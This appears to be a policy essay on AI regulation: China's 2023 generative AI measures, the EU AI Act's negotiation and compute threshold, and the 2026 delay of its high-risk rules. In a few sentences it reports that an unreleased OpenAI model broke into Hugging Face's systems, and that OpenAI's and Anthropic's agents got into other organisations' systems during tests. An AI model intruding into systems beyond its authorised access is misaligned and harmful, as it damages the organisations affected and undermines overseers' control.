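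The government kept its technical staff after the order ended. The US AI Safety Institute, which tested models with its British counterpart in 2024, continued under the Trump administration as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But developers no longer had a general legal duty to report to the government, and in late 2026 Congress was still only considering bills on frontier models. A president could restore the reporting duty quickly, but the government has no continuous record of training runs from the years in which AI began to speed up its own development.

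Because Biden acted by executive order, he could respond seven months after the open letter, but his successor could also revoke the order in a day. A law would have taken longer to pass and been harder to repeal. Several states wrote their own laws in the meantime.

### China's draft and final rules

On 11 April 2023, the day Italy's Garante gave OpenAI its list of conditions, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. Chinese companies were just introducing their own chatbots, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. The regulator already had rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic images, audio and text, and it required companies to file their algorithms in a register.

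It took comments for a month. On 13 July, together with six other agencies, as China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* records, it issued the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. They were noticeably milder than the draft:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
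|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
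| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, suspension or termination of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension of the service, with no separate fine |
| Research not offered to the public | No exemption | Exempt |

The change on accuracy was the most sensible. No developer in 2023 could guarantee that all of a chatbot's answers were true, so every chatbot in China would have violated the draft rules from launch. Companies can meet the final duty to improve accuracy, though it is harder to enforce.

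Dropping the fines had a limited effect, because the maximum was about $14,500, a trivial sum for a company such as Baidu, and the regulator kept the power to suspend a service. Companies could still face penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

The exemption for research mattered more, because a company, university or laboratory could train any model and the measures applied only when it offered a service to the public in mainland China. China's rules slowed the release of chatbots but did not pause their development. LeCun had recommended much the same division between research and public services in April.

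The regulator kept its political demands. Providers still had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that might undermine the state. Services able to influence public opinion had to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. Zou and Zhang say the measures were particularly concerned with the safety and security of content. This helps explain why China moved so fast. Its officials most wanted to prevent speech they already censored, so they did not have to work out what a future model might be able to do. Britain would have been slower even with the same political system, because its white paper was also concerned with dangers that nobody yet knew how to measure.

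### Acting before being sure

The Chinese regulator called its measures interim, which let it impose duties while admitting that it might have got them wrong. Ministries can issue such measures without waiting for the national legislature to pass a law. Companies must comply at once but know that the text may change. The regulator can write the duties in general terms and work out the details as it sees how companies behave.

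The measures took effect on 15 August (CMS, *China Promulgated Framework Regulations on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). On 31 August Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the general public after receiving approval. In February 2024 a national standards committee set out what a security assessment should involve. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Staff draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers have to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a separate set of ordinary questions, so a company can't pass simply by building a chatbot that declines to answer.

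These figures gave companies specific targets, and the regulator would have struggled to choose them well in April 2023, before it had examined any services. The method resembles Collingridge's own advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Britain's white paper followed the same idea, with the department promising to monitor and adapt. But Chinese companies had duties to meet while their regulator was learning, and it learned partly from their applications for approval, whereas British officials had to ask companies for information.

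An interim rule also has drawbacks. Companies cannot easily plan around requirements that may change, and vague wording gives officials a good deal of discretion. In China, courts and newspapers do little to check regulators, so a company that disagrees with an official's interpretation has few ways to challenge it. The measures also have no expiry date, so calling them "interim" does not guarantee a review.

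### China's later rules

China has added to the interim measures rather than replaced them with a general law. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, put support for AI development and the management of its risks into a national statute for the first time. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, so China, much like Britain, has put off general AI legislation.

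The approval system has not kept Chinese companies off the market. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. This suggests that a country can regulate chatbots early without stopping its industry. But it is weak evidence of how much the rules held the industry back, because nobody can observe how many services companies would have launched without them, or which small developers gave up before applying.

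Chinese officials can still suspend a registered chatbot, a power that no AI law gives British officials. They have less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download. The British committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, and that they are difficult to control once released. The interim measures apply to a company that uses one to offer a service to the public in mainland China, but officials cannot use them to recall copies already running elsewhere.

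The exemption for research is also harder to justify now than in 2023, when it was reasonable to assume that a chatbot could do little harm until people used it. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. If an unreleased Chinese model did the same, its developer might have broken China's laws on hacking, but the interim measures would not have required anyone to assess the model first.

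## The EU AI Act negotiations after ChatGPT

When ChatGPT came out, the EU was already well into negotiating the AI Act, a general law on AI. Legislators could finish the Act as planned, add rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT, or pass the Act and study those models separately before regulating them. They added the rules and reached a deal in December 2023. The official who led the drafting of the original text thinks they should have taken more time.

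### A law about uses

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft on 21 April 2021. Gabriele Mazzini (2025), in *EU AI Act*, summarises the scheme he drafted as four groups:

- a few uses that the law bans, such as social scoring
- high-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical devices, for which a company must meet a list of requirements and pass a conformity assessment before it sells the system
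- chatbots and deepfakes, which must come with a notice so that people know they are dealing with AI
- everything else, which the law leaves alone.

Whether a system was high-risk depended on its "intended purpose". The provider would state this purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, according to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023). That works well for a program built to screen job applicants, but a language model has no single purpose, and only some of its uses are high-risk.

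In February 2023 Helberger and Diakopoulos argued that neither obvious way of fitting general-purpose models into the scheme would work. If the duties began only when a customer put a model to a high-risk use, any bias or unlawfully collected data in the model would already have spread to every product built on it. Under the draft at the time, a developer could also escape the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. But if every general-purpose model counted as high-risk because somebody might use it that way, developers would face heavy duties for software that people mostly use for harmless things.

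Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed a separate "general-risk" category instead, with duties designed for these models. Some duties would cover developers' use of writers' and artists' work for training without permission or payment. They also wanted regulators to check the contracts between developers and customers. OpenAI was already imposing its own list of riskier uses on customers, and nobody was checking whether such terms were fair.

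### The Council's position of December 2022

Two bodies have to agree on an EU law after the Commission proposes it: the Parliament, whose members voters elect, and the Council, which represents national governments. Each adopts its own position, and negotiators then work out a common text in meetings called trilogues. The rules for general-purpose models changed at every stage:

| Date | Whose text | Rules for general-purpose models |
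|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission | None |
| 6 December 2022 | Council | Some high-risk requirements, with the details to follow after further study |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament | Binding duties for all foundation models, and more for generative ones |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| 8 December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for all, and stricter ones for the most powerful |

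The Council adopted its position six days after the release of ChatGPT, too soon for it to have been a response. National governments had already spent a year discussing how to treat general-purpose AI. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) traces the discussion to Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021 and suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France took up the question when it held the chair in 2022.

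The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) proposed extending some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted the public and carried out a detailed impact assessment. The Commission would then specify how the requirements applied through an implementing act, a binding rule that it can make without passing a new law. This was a partial regulatory pause, since it would have secured the power to regulate these systems but postponed the decision about how to do so.

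Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, accused the Council of putting off the problem. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for industry, told a parliamentary hearing on 2 March 2023 that the EU would not regulate ChatGPT because it was "a specific application" and there would be a different one tomorrow. He was right that a law written for one chatbot would soon be out of date, but rules for the underlying models, on which companies could build thousands of applications, would still apply to the next chatbot.

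MLex reported on 17 March that the Parliament's negotiators were discussing duties for developers of general-purpose systems, such as documenting how a system behaves and assessing how people might misuse it. The Future of Life Institute's open letter is dated five days later, so the idea cannot have come from the letter.

### Parliament answers the open letter

The letter may still have made them more determined. Twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the Act, from the Greens to the conservative right, replied with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They wrote that recent advances had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". They had concluded that a law about high-risk uses also needed "a complementary set of preliminary rules" for powerful general-purpose systems, and they promised to put these rules in the Act.

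The members shared some of the institute's concerns but rejected its "more alarmist statements" and did not support a halt to training. They asked companies to make their models safer and to be more open with regulators. They also asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to call a world summit on AI, though Britain was the first to hold one. Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that he was "delighted" by the reply, The Jerusalem Post reported. He said the members could think what they liked of the letter "as long as they do the right thing".

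The MEPs paused only briefly for reflection, and the timetable slipped by about two weeks. The Next Web reported in April 2023 that the committees were due to agree a common position by the 26th. They voted on 11 May, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. April was the natural moment to propose a separate law on general-purpose models, since the MEPs had just recognised that the problem differed from the one the Act was meant to solve, but they decided to address both problems at once.

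Some in the technology industry saw no need for a pause or extra rules. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Instead of Hitting the Brakes on AI* argued that halting research would deprive society of AI's benefits, and that the Commission's existing proposal "already properly addresses the risks". The second claim is hard to defend, because the proposal did not deal with general-purpose AI.

### The rules for foundation models

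The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*. It defined a foundation model as one that is "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, Inside Privacy reported. The Berkman Klein Center's *The EU AI Act*, from a research centre at Harvard, describes what developers would have to do:

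- identify and reduce risks through design and testing before they put a model on the market
- make sure the model performs adequately and limit the energy it uses
- register the model in an EU database, with its capabilities and any risks they had not dealt with.

Developers of generative models would also need safeguards against content that breaks EU law, and would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023).

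The duty to reduce risks was the most ambitious and the hardest to meet. The Commission's draft covered risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Parliament had added risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. A developer can test whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon, but it is much less clear what test would show that a model is safe for democracy. The Berkman Klein Center warned that such broad aims might burden developers and weaken the law. It preferred more concrete requirements, such as giving researchers access to models and data.

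Over 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Airbus and Renault, told the EU in a letter that the Act could "undermine Europe's competitiveness and technological autonomy". They feared that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would stop funding European models. OpenAI also warned that it might leave the EU if the rules were too strict. Companies facing new costs have good reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI had just changed its service so that it could operate in Italy again.

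ChatGPT arrived while the Parliament was still working on its position, so legislators could change the bill without reopening a finished law. The Berkman Klein Center welcomed this opportunity but asked how often the EU could count on "such fortunate timing". It recommended pilot projects and regular reviews of the law so that the EU would depend less on luck.

### France, Germany and Italy object

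The trilogues began in June and nearly failed over foundation models. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the three largest EU countries, France, Germany and Italy, came out strongly against the Parliament's approach on 10 November, and the future of the whole Act became uncertain. A few days later, the three countries set out their alternative in an informal diplomatic document, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

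The three governments returned to the logic of 2021, writing that the risks lay in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The mandatory part was a model card, in which a developer would describe a model's size, intended use, limitations and test results. An official body could check the cards and make suspected violations public.

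Nobody would face penalties at first. After an observation period, governments could introduce them if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not fix the breaches, but only following a further analysis and impact assessment. The proposal would have paused enforcement in order to learn. Part of it was sensible, because nobody had tried rules for foundation models before and regulators could have seen from the model cards what developers were able to measure.

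The plan had two serious weaknesses. The three governments wanted the observation period to have "a defined duration" but did not suggest one, so the wait for penalties could have lasted years. Penalties could follow only from breaches of the transparency rules, so a developer that honestly published alarming test results would not have been penalized. France and Germany were also protecting their own industry, since the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were developing such models and had pressed for lighter rules.

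"This is a declaration of war," an unnamed Parliament official said in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

### The deal and the threshold of 10²⁵

The negotiators settled on 8 December after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The final text drops the term "foundation model" and speaks of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many different tasks and which companies can build into other products. It has two tiers:

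| | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Technical documents for the authorities, and information for companies that build on the model | The same |
| Copyright | A policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training data | The same |
| Safety | No specific duties | Evaluation and adversarial testing, reduction of risks, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |
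| Open-source models | Exempt from the documentation duties | No exemption |

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk, meaning that it could harm society on a large scale, if its developer used at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. By the estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches this level after training on

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens

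or about 17 trillion. Mazzini described how the negotiators arrived at the threshold in an interview with Samila, in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. They had to find a way to separate the two tiers "very quickly", and compute was "the only somewhat clear criterion". It also had the advantage of combining the size of the model and the amount of data in one number. President Biden's executive order, issued less than six weeks before the deal, had used compute too, and Mazzini said this played a key role.

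The EU set its training-compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice the EU threshold, so the EU would regulate the kind of model that had caused the alarm, which Biden's order did not cover. The disadvantage is that the EU threshold will become outdated sooner. At 4.4-fold growth a year, the largest training runs go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about a year and a half.

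The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also add a model below the threshold to the stricter tier on other grounds, which is useful now that developers get more of their gains from post-training. Choosing the number hastily is much less harmful because officials can correct it later.

France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding duties and the two tiers, but the law included both. It does let companies show that they comply by following a code of practice, and the Commission could not fine anyone in the first year after the duties began to apply. In effect, the three governments won an observation period of fixed length.

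The deal's survival was uncertain until the governments' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. The Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, less than three months before the European elections. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

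The Act does not apply to systems that companies use only for research, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). China also exempted research from its rules that year. This gap in the EU deal has since become more important. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 scientific advisers were calling for closer oversight of models that companies develop for their own use. More time in 2023 would probably not have closed the gap, because few people then saw unreleased models as a danger.

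### Mazzini's case against the haste

In September 2025 Mazzini, who had left the Commission, told the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung that solid laws do not come about "under the influence of alarmism and time pressure". By his account, as reported in the Silicon Continent blog post *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, the arrival of ChatGPT created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". The open letter added to the mood, as did a 2023 speech in which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned that AI might lead to human extinction. The terms of the Commission and the Parliament were due to end in 2024, and "everyone was keen to pass a law fast". Legislators therefore added a new section to a nearly finished law when, in his view, they should have started a careful, separate process.

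If Mazzini is right, the Future of Life Institute, which had wanted to give governments more time, helped to make European legislators hurry.

Nick Clegg, a former member of the Parliament who was then a senior executive at Meta, says he warned legislators at the time. He compared their work to building a plane in flight and called the result "a dog's dinner" (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He thinks they should have paused to see whether they needed a different law. Meta had an interest in such a pause because it was releasing its own large models.

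Mazzini's evidence is strongest on the details. The threshold that decides which companies must test their models for catastrophic dangers was chosen quickly at the end of the talks, and it deserved more care. In his slides, he also criticises the rules on general-purpose AI for being vague and leaving the essentials to the code of practice. The code was published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it explained began to apply. Until then, companies that wanted to prepare had only a few general articles to work from.

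But some of what he dislikes about the Act predates the haste of 2023. He told Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, that he would now start sector by sector, with a few clear high-risk uses, and would have given small companies bolder exemptions. The broad approach across all sectors goes back to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Silicon Continent, which is very critical of the Act, points out that the high-risk categories and the complicated system of national authorities also came before the rush. EU legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules, the part of the Act they had spent the most time on.

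Mazzini has also become more critical. In mid-2024 he told Samila that the adjustable threshold helped make the law "future-proof" and that the EU had gained an advantage by moving first. A year later he doubted whether the EU should regulate AI technology at all. He may have learned from watching the law in operation, but someone who now thinks the whole project was a mistake will naturally also object to its last stage.

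### Uuk's case that the procedure worked

Risto Uuk, by contrast, says the gap was known early, because the Future of Life Institute and others pointed it out during a public consultation in August 2021. ChatGPT only made it "politically impossible to ignore". He argues that the procedure then worked as it should, with the Council making a start, the Parliament writing a dedicated set of rules, and the negotiators combining the two.

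Uuk has a stake in the general-purpose rules he defends. He helped shape them, and he is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter. Gstrein and colleagues cite a paper he co-wrote during the trilogues, which recommended including foundation models and generative AI in a single category of general-purpose AI. The final text does much the same. Mazzini has the opposite interest, since he blames other people's additions to a text he drafted.

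The main dates do not depend on either man's word. The Council's position, published in December 2022, contains provisions on general-purpose AI that governments must have discussed before they had seen ChatGPT, and MLex confirmed in March 2023 that they had. So Uuk is right that ChatGPT did not take the negotiators by surprise. They knew about the gap for two years, but not how to fill it. In December 2022 the Council had only a plan to have the Commission write rules, and the two tiers and the threshold came out of the final months of talks. Mazzini is the better guide to how the negotiators made those decisions.

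Mazzini considers the law's rules vague, while Uuk sees a deliberate choice to keep the details out of a law that is hard to amend. Nearly a thousand participants helped to draft the code, and officials can update it without reopening the Act. Uuk has the better argument on this point, because legislators in 2023 could not have written precise tests for the models of 2026. Helberger and Diakopoulos had also warned them against fixing details too firmly. However, this flexibility creates uncertainty for companies, and the code is voluntary. More than 20 companies have signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

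Neither man could yet point to much evidence of how well the rules work, because the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, order a model off the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Within about three weeks of gaining these powers, it asked several companies how they were complying. Uuk told Jahangir that these reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Commission has also been looking into incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reportedly got into other organisations' systems during tests. Legislating gave the EU a legal right to such information, which British officials lack.

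It is less certain whether the Commission will use its powers firmly. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, says the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Axel Voss, one of the twelve members who answered the open letter in 2023, says companies are not doing enough to keep control of their models and that enforcement is too weak.

### When waiting pays

Mazzini and Uuk are really arguing about whether a better law would have been worth the delay, and a simple sum shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that legislators can make a rule now or study the problem for t years first. Let p be the chance that a rule made now is bad and q the chance that a later one is. L is the cost of a bad rule, and h is the harm that people suffer each year without any rule. Waiting pays if

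(p − q) × L > h × t

The left side is the loss legislators can expect to avoid by making a better rule, and the right side is the harm done while they wait. In an invented example, p = 0.5, q = 0.3, L = 100 and h = 12, with L and h in any common unit. The expected reduction in loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Waiting one year causes 12 units of harm, for a net gain of 8. Waiting two years causes 24, for a net loss of 4. The break-even point is 20 months.

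The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

- **Learning.** The study has to teach legislators something. Erixon made this point in Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, about later calls to delay the Act: a pause postpones a law without improving it. If nobody learns anything, p equals q and waiting never pays. If a second year of study brought q down to 0.15, the saving would be 35, and two years would be better than one.
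- **Correction.** A bad rule costs less if officials can fix it easily. If L is 50 instead of 100, the saving falls to 10 and even one year is too long. The Commission's power to change the threshold therefore weakens the case for having waited.
- **Harm.** If models do little harm without special rules, waiting is cheap. With h = 2, legislators could afford to study the problem for ten years.

Mazzini would presumably choose a high p and a low h. The Future of Life Institute, which fears catastrophe, would choose a very high h.

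### The 2024 elections

This calculation assumes that legislators who wait can still act later. In 2023 many doubted that they could. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) recalls that when the talks stalled over foundation models, people questioned whether a deal was possible before the June 2024 elections. A new Parliament could have taken up the unfinished bill, but its new members might have had other priorities.

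Let r be the chance that waiting leads to no rule at all, and N the harm that people then suffer after the wait is over. If no rule comes, people bear that harm, though they are also spared the risk of a bad rule, which is worth qL. Waiting now pays only if

(p − q) × L > h × t + r × (N − qL)

With the same numbers and a one-year wait, if losing this chance means ten more years without a rule, then N = 120 and qL = 30, so the condition becomes 20 > 12 + 90r. Waiting is better only if r is below about 9 per cent. If the next chance comes after five years, N is 60 and the limit rises to about 27 per cent.

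The real risk was probably higher than 9 per cent, given how quickly the mood changed. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, told the new Parliament that Europe should move on from "trying to restrain this technology" and learn how to benefit from it. The Commission also withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which was meant to settle who pays when AI causes harm. Jahangir found members of the Parliament still asking for a replacement in October 2026. A separate law on general-purpose models could easily have been withdrawn too.

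A separate process would also have taken much longer than a year. The AI Act took three years and three months to go from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, a law proposed in January 2025 would enter into force in April 2028. A narrower law might have taken less time, but it would still have arrived well after the incidents of 2026.

A person who agrees with Mazzini's later view can reply that losing the law would not have mattered much. The calculation supports this if the harm is small. With h = 2, ten years without a rule leads to a loss of 20, less than the expected loss of 30 from a later rule that might be bad. The disagreement about haste is therefore largely about how dangerous these models are, which also divides people over a development pause.

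The Council's plan of December 2022 dealt well with the risk from the elections. It would have put the power to regulate general-purpose models into the Act and left the rules themselves until after an impact assessment, so legislators could have studied the problem without losing their chance to act. Its weakness was that the Commission alone would have made the important choices. Mazzini told Samila that under EU law the legislature has to settle the essential elements itself. The final Act comes fairly close to a workable version of this plan. It sets out the main duties and leaves the details to a code of practice and a threshold that officials can change. Given what they knew in 2023, legislators were right to finish before the elections, but they could have spent some of the eight months between their April letter and the December deal properly studying where to draw the line between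 the two tiers.

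## The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI

EU legislators passed the AI Act before the 2024 elections but gave companies until August 2026 to meet its duties for most high-risk systems. Six days before that deadline, an amendment postponing it by 16 months came into force. This was a regulatory pause in the strict sense, because the duties stayed in the law but companies did not yet have to meet them.

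### Why companies were waiting for standards

Legislators spread the Act's duties over the three years after it entered into force. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027.

A company that sells a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, let people oversee the system and make it accurate enough for its purpose. The Act does not specify how accurate a recruitment program must be or how to test its accuracy. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law before it is listed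 in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the duties the standard covers. A company can comply without a standard, but it then has to work out for itself what the law requires, and the authorities may disagree.

Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed the relevant standards. When a product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if they have also applied standards, or the Commission's own specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. Otherwise an outside body must check the product, and national governments were late in setting up the authorities that approve these bodies.

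The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, seven months before legislators agreed on the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025 (European Parliament research service). Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. In December 2025 the group writing the standard on datasets was still asking for contributions, and another group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the risk-management draft. The Commission had also found that the cybersecurity draft did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, so its drafters were rewriting it.

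CEN and CENELEC had already taken emergency measures in October. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The two organisations would also skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well, and deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the standards committee thought this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Even with these shortcuts, the target for the standards was the last quarter of 2026, after the main duties were due to begin.

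### The campaign to stop the clock

Businesses and governments began asking the EU to "stop the clock" in the first half of 2025. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman answered the next day that there would be no pause. Erixon, an economist who runs a Brussels think tank, notes that the Danish government made a similar call as it was taking over the chair of the Council that month.

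Draghi added his support in September, a year after his report on Europe's competitiveness. He wanted to pause the high-risk stage until the EU better understood its drawbacks. This condition is much looser than waiting for standards, because anyone can check whether a standard exists, but people could argue indefinitely about whether they understood a law's drawbacks well enough.

On 19 November 2025, within five months of ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It did not propose delaying the duties for general-purpose models, which already applied.

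### From a condition to fixed dates

In the Commission's version, the high-risk duties would start only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready. Companies would then have six months to comply for high-risk uses and 12 months for AI in products. If the support never came, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

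The Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept only these final dates. The law firm Pinsent Masons said the delay was meant to give policymakers more time for standards, tools and guidelines. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026 and intended to adopt it before 2 August, according to the European Parliament. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

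| Rules | Original start | Start under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, otherwise unchanged |
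| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Fixed dates were the better choice. Companies help draft the standards, and under the Commission's version a company that disliked the duties could have postponed them by helping to delay a draft. Companies can also plan more easily for a fixed date than for a decision the Commission might announce at any time. But the duties will start on schedule even if the standards are late again, which was the problem legislators were trying to solve.

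### What went ahead

The National Law Review warned companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation. The Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay for high-risk systems, but from the same date had to tell customers when they were using a chatbot.

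Legislators also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban applies to apps made for this purpose, and to more general tools if users can reliably get such results without much technical effort and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A company can still develop a model that is able to make such images, as long as it adds proper safeguards before putting a product on the market.

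The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement. The Commission's AI Office became solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU and fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses.

### Whether the missing standards justified a delay

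The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready in time. They wrote that applying the rules on schedule would have risked a significant increase in costs. This is the best argument for the delay. Without standards, two companies selling similar recruitment software could have spent heavily on different tests, and one country's authorities might have accepted both while another's accepted neither.

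But the EU has started other duties without harmonised standards. When the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, companies had only the new code of practice to guide them, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. The ban on nudification apps took effect about four months after it became law, although the "reasonable and adequate" safeguards it refers to are no easier to define than the adequate accuracy required of high-risk systems.

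There are good reasons to treat high-risk systems differently. The few companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models can afford lawyers and large testing teams, whereas the high-risk duties cover many small companies with much less expertise. The nudification ban is narrower than those duties and addresses an obvious harm. Some delay was therefore reasonable, particularly for small companies and for manufacturers that could not assess their own products without standards.

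Officials could have made the postponement less necessary, though. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are missing, and a company that follows them gets much the same legal protection. The Commission had known since the spring of 2025 that the standards were late. Writing specifications would have taken time and the same scarce expertise, but the Commission could have started with the most urgent subjects.

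Supporters also argued that a delay would give companies legal certainty, but it did so only once it became law. For more than eight months after the Commission's proposal, the old date remained the law even though it was widely expected to change. Cautious companies had to keep spending money to prepare for August 2026, while competitors that gambled on the amendment saved that money.

### Competitiveness

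Supporters of a postponement also said it could help Europe compete, because companies would invest more in AI if they faced fewer rules. Erixon, a critic of the Act, sees some merit in this argument. Companies that do not know whether their products will be legal may not develop them, and Europe is trying to catch up with countries that invest far more in AI.

But Erixon thinks a pause of one or two years is much too short to make a difference, because the gap is far bigger. The Act is only one of several laws that affect AI in Europe. The GDPR restricts the data that companies can use for training, and companies have already cited the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act as reasons not to launch AI services in the EU. He suspects that changing the AI Act alone would do little for the economy. He would rather the EU cancelled the Act, reviewed all these laws together and wrote a better regulation.

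He is probably right about the short pause. An investor deciding whether to fund a European start-up looks many years ahead, and the same duties will apply from December 2027. The delay saves companies some compliance costs for 16 months, but this is a small gain when the argument is about Europe's place in the world economy.

### Who loses from the delay

Opponents mainly object that the delay leaves people without the Act's protections for longer. The maker of a program that wrongly rejects job applicants or overstates the risk of lending to someone has another 16 months before it must meet the Act's requirements on bias and accuracy. The GDPR and anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a rejected applicant usually cannot tell that a faulty program was responsible. The high-risk duties would have required the company to look for the fault before selling the system.

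Nobody has measured how much harm the delay will do, so the harm is hard to weigh against the savings. The amount of harm depends on how many of these systems are faulty, and companies that do not have to test them properly have little reason to find out.

Opponents also say that the delay penalises companies that prepared on time. Those companies paid for tests, documents and staff, while their slower competitors got more than an extra year to comply. Most of this work will still be useful in 2027, so the companies that prepared lost less than they spent. The effect on future deadlines may matter more, since companies have now seen that the EU will postpone a deadline if enough of them are not ready.

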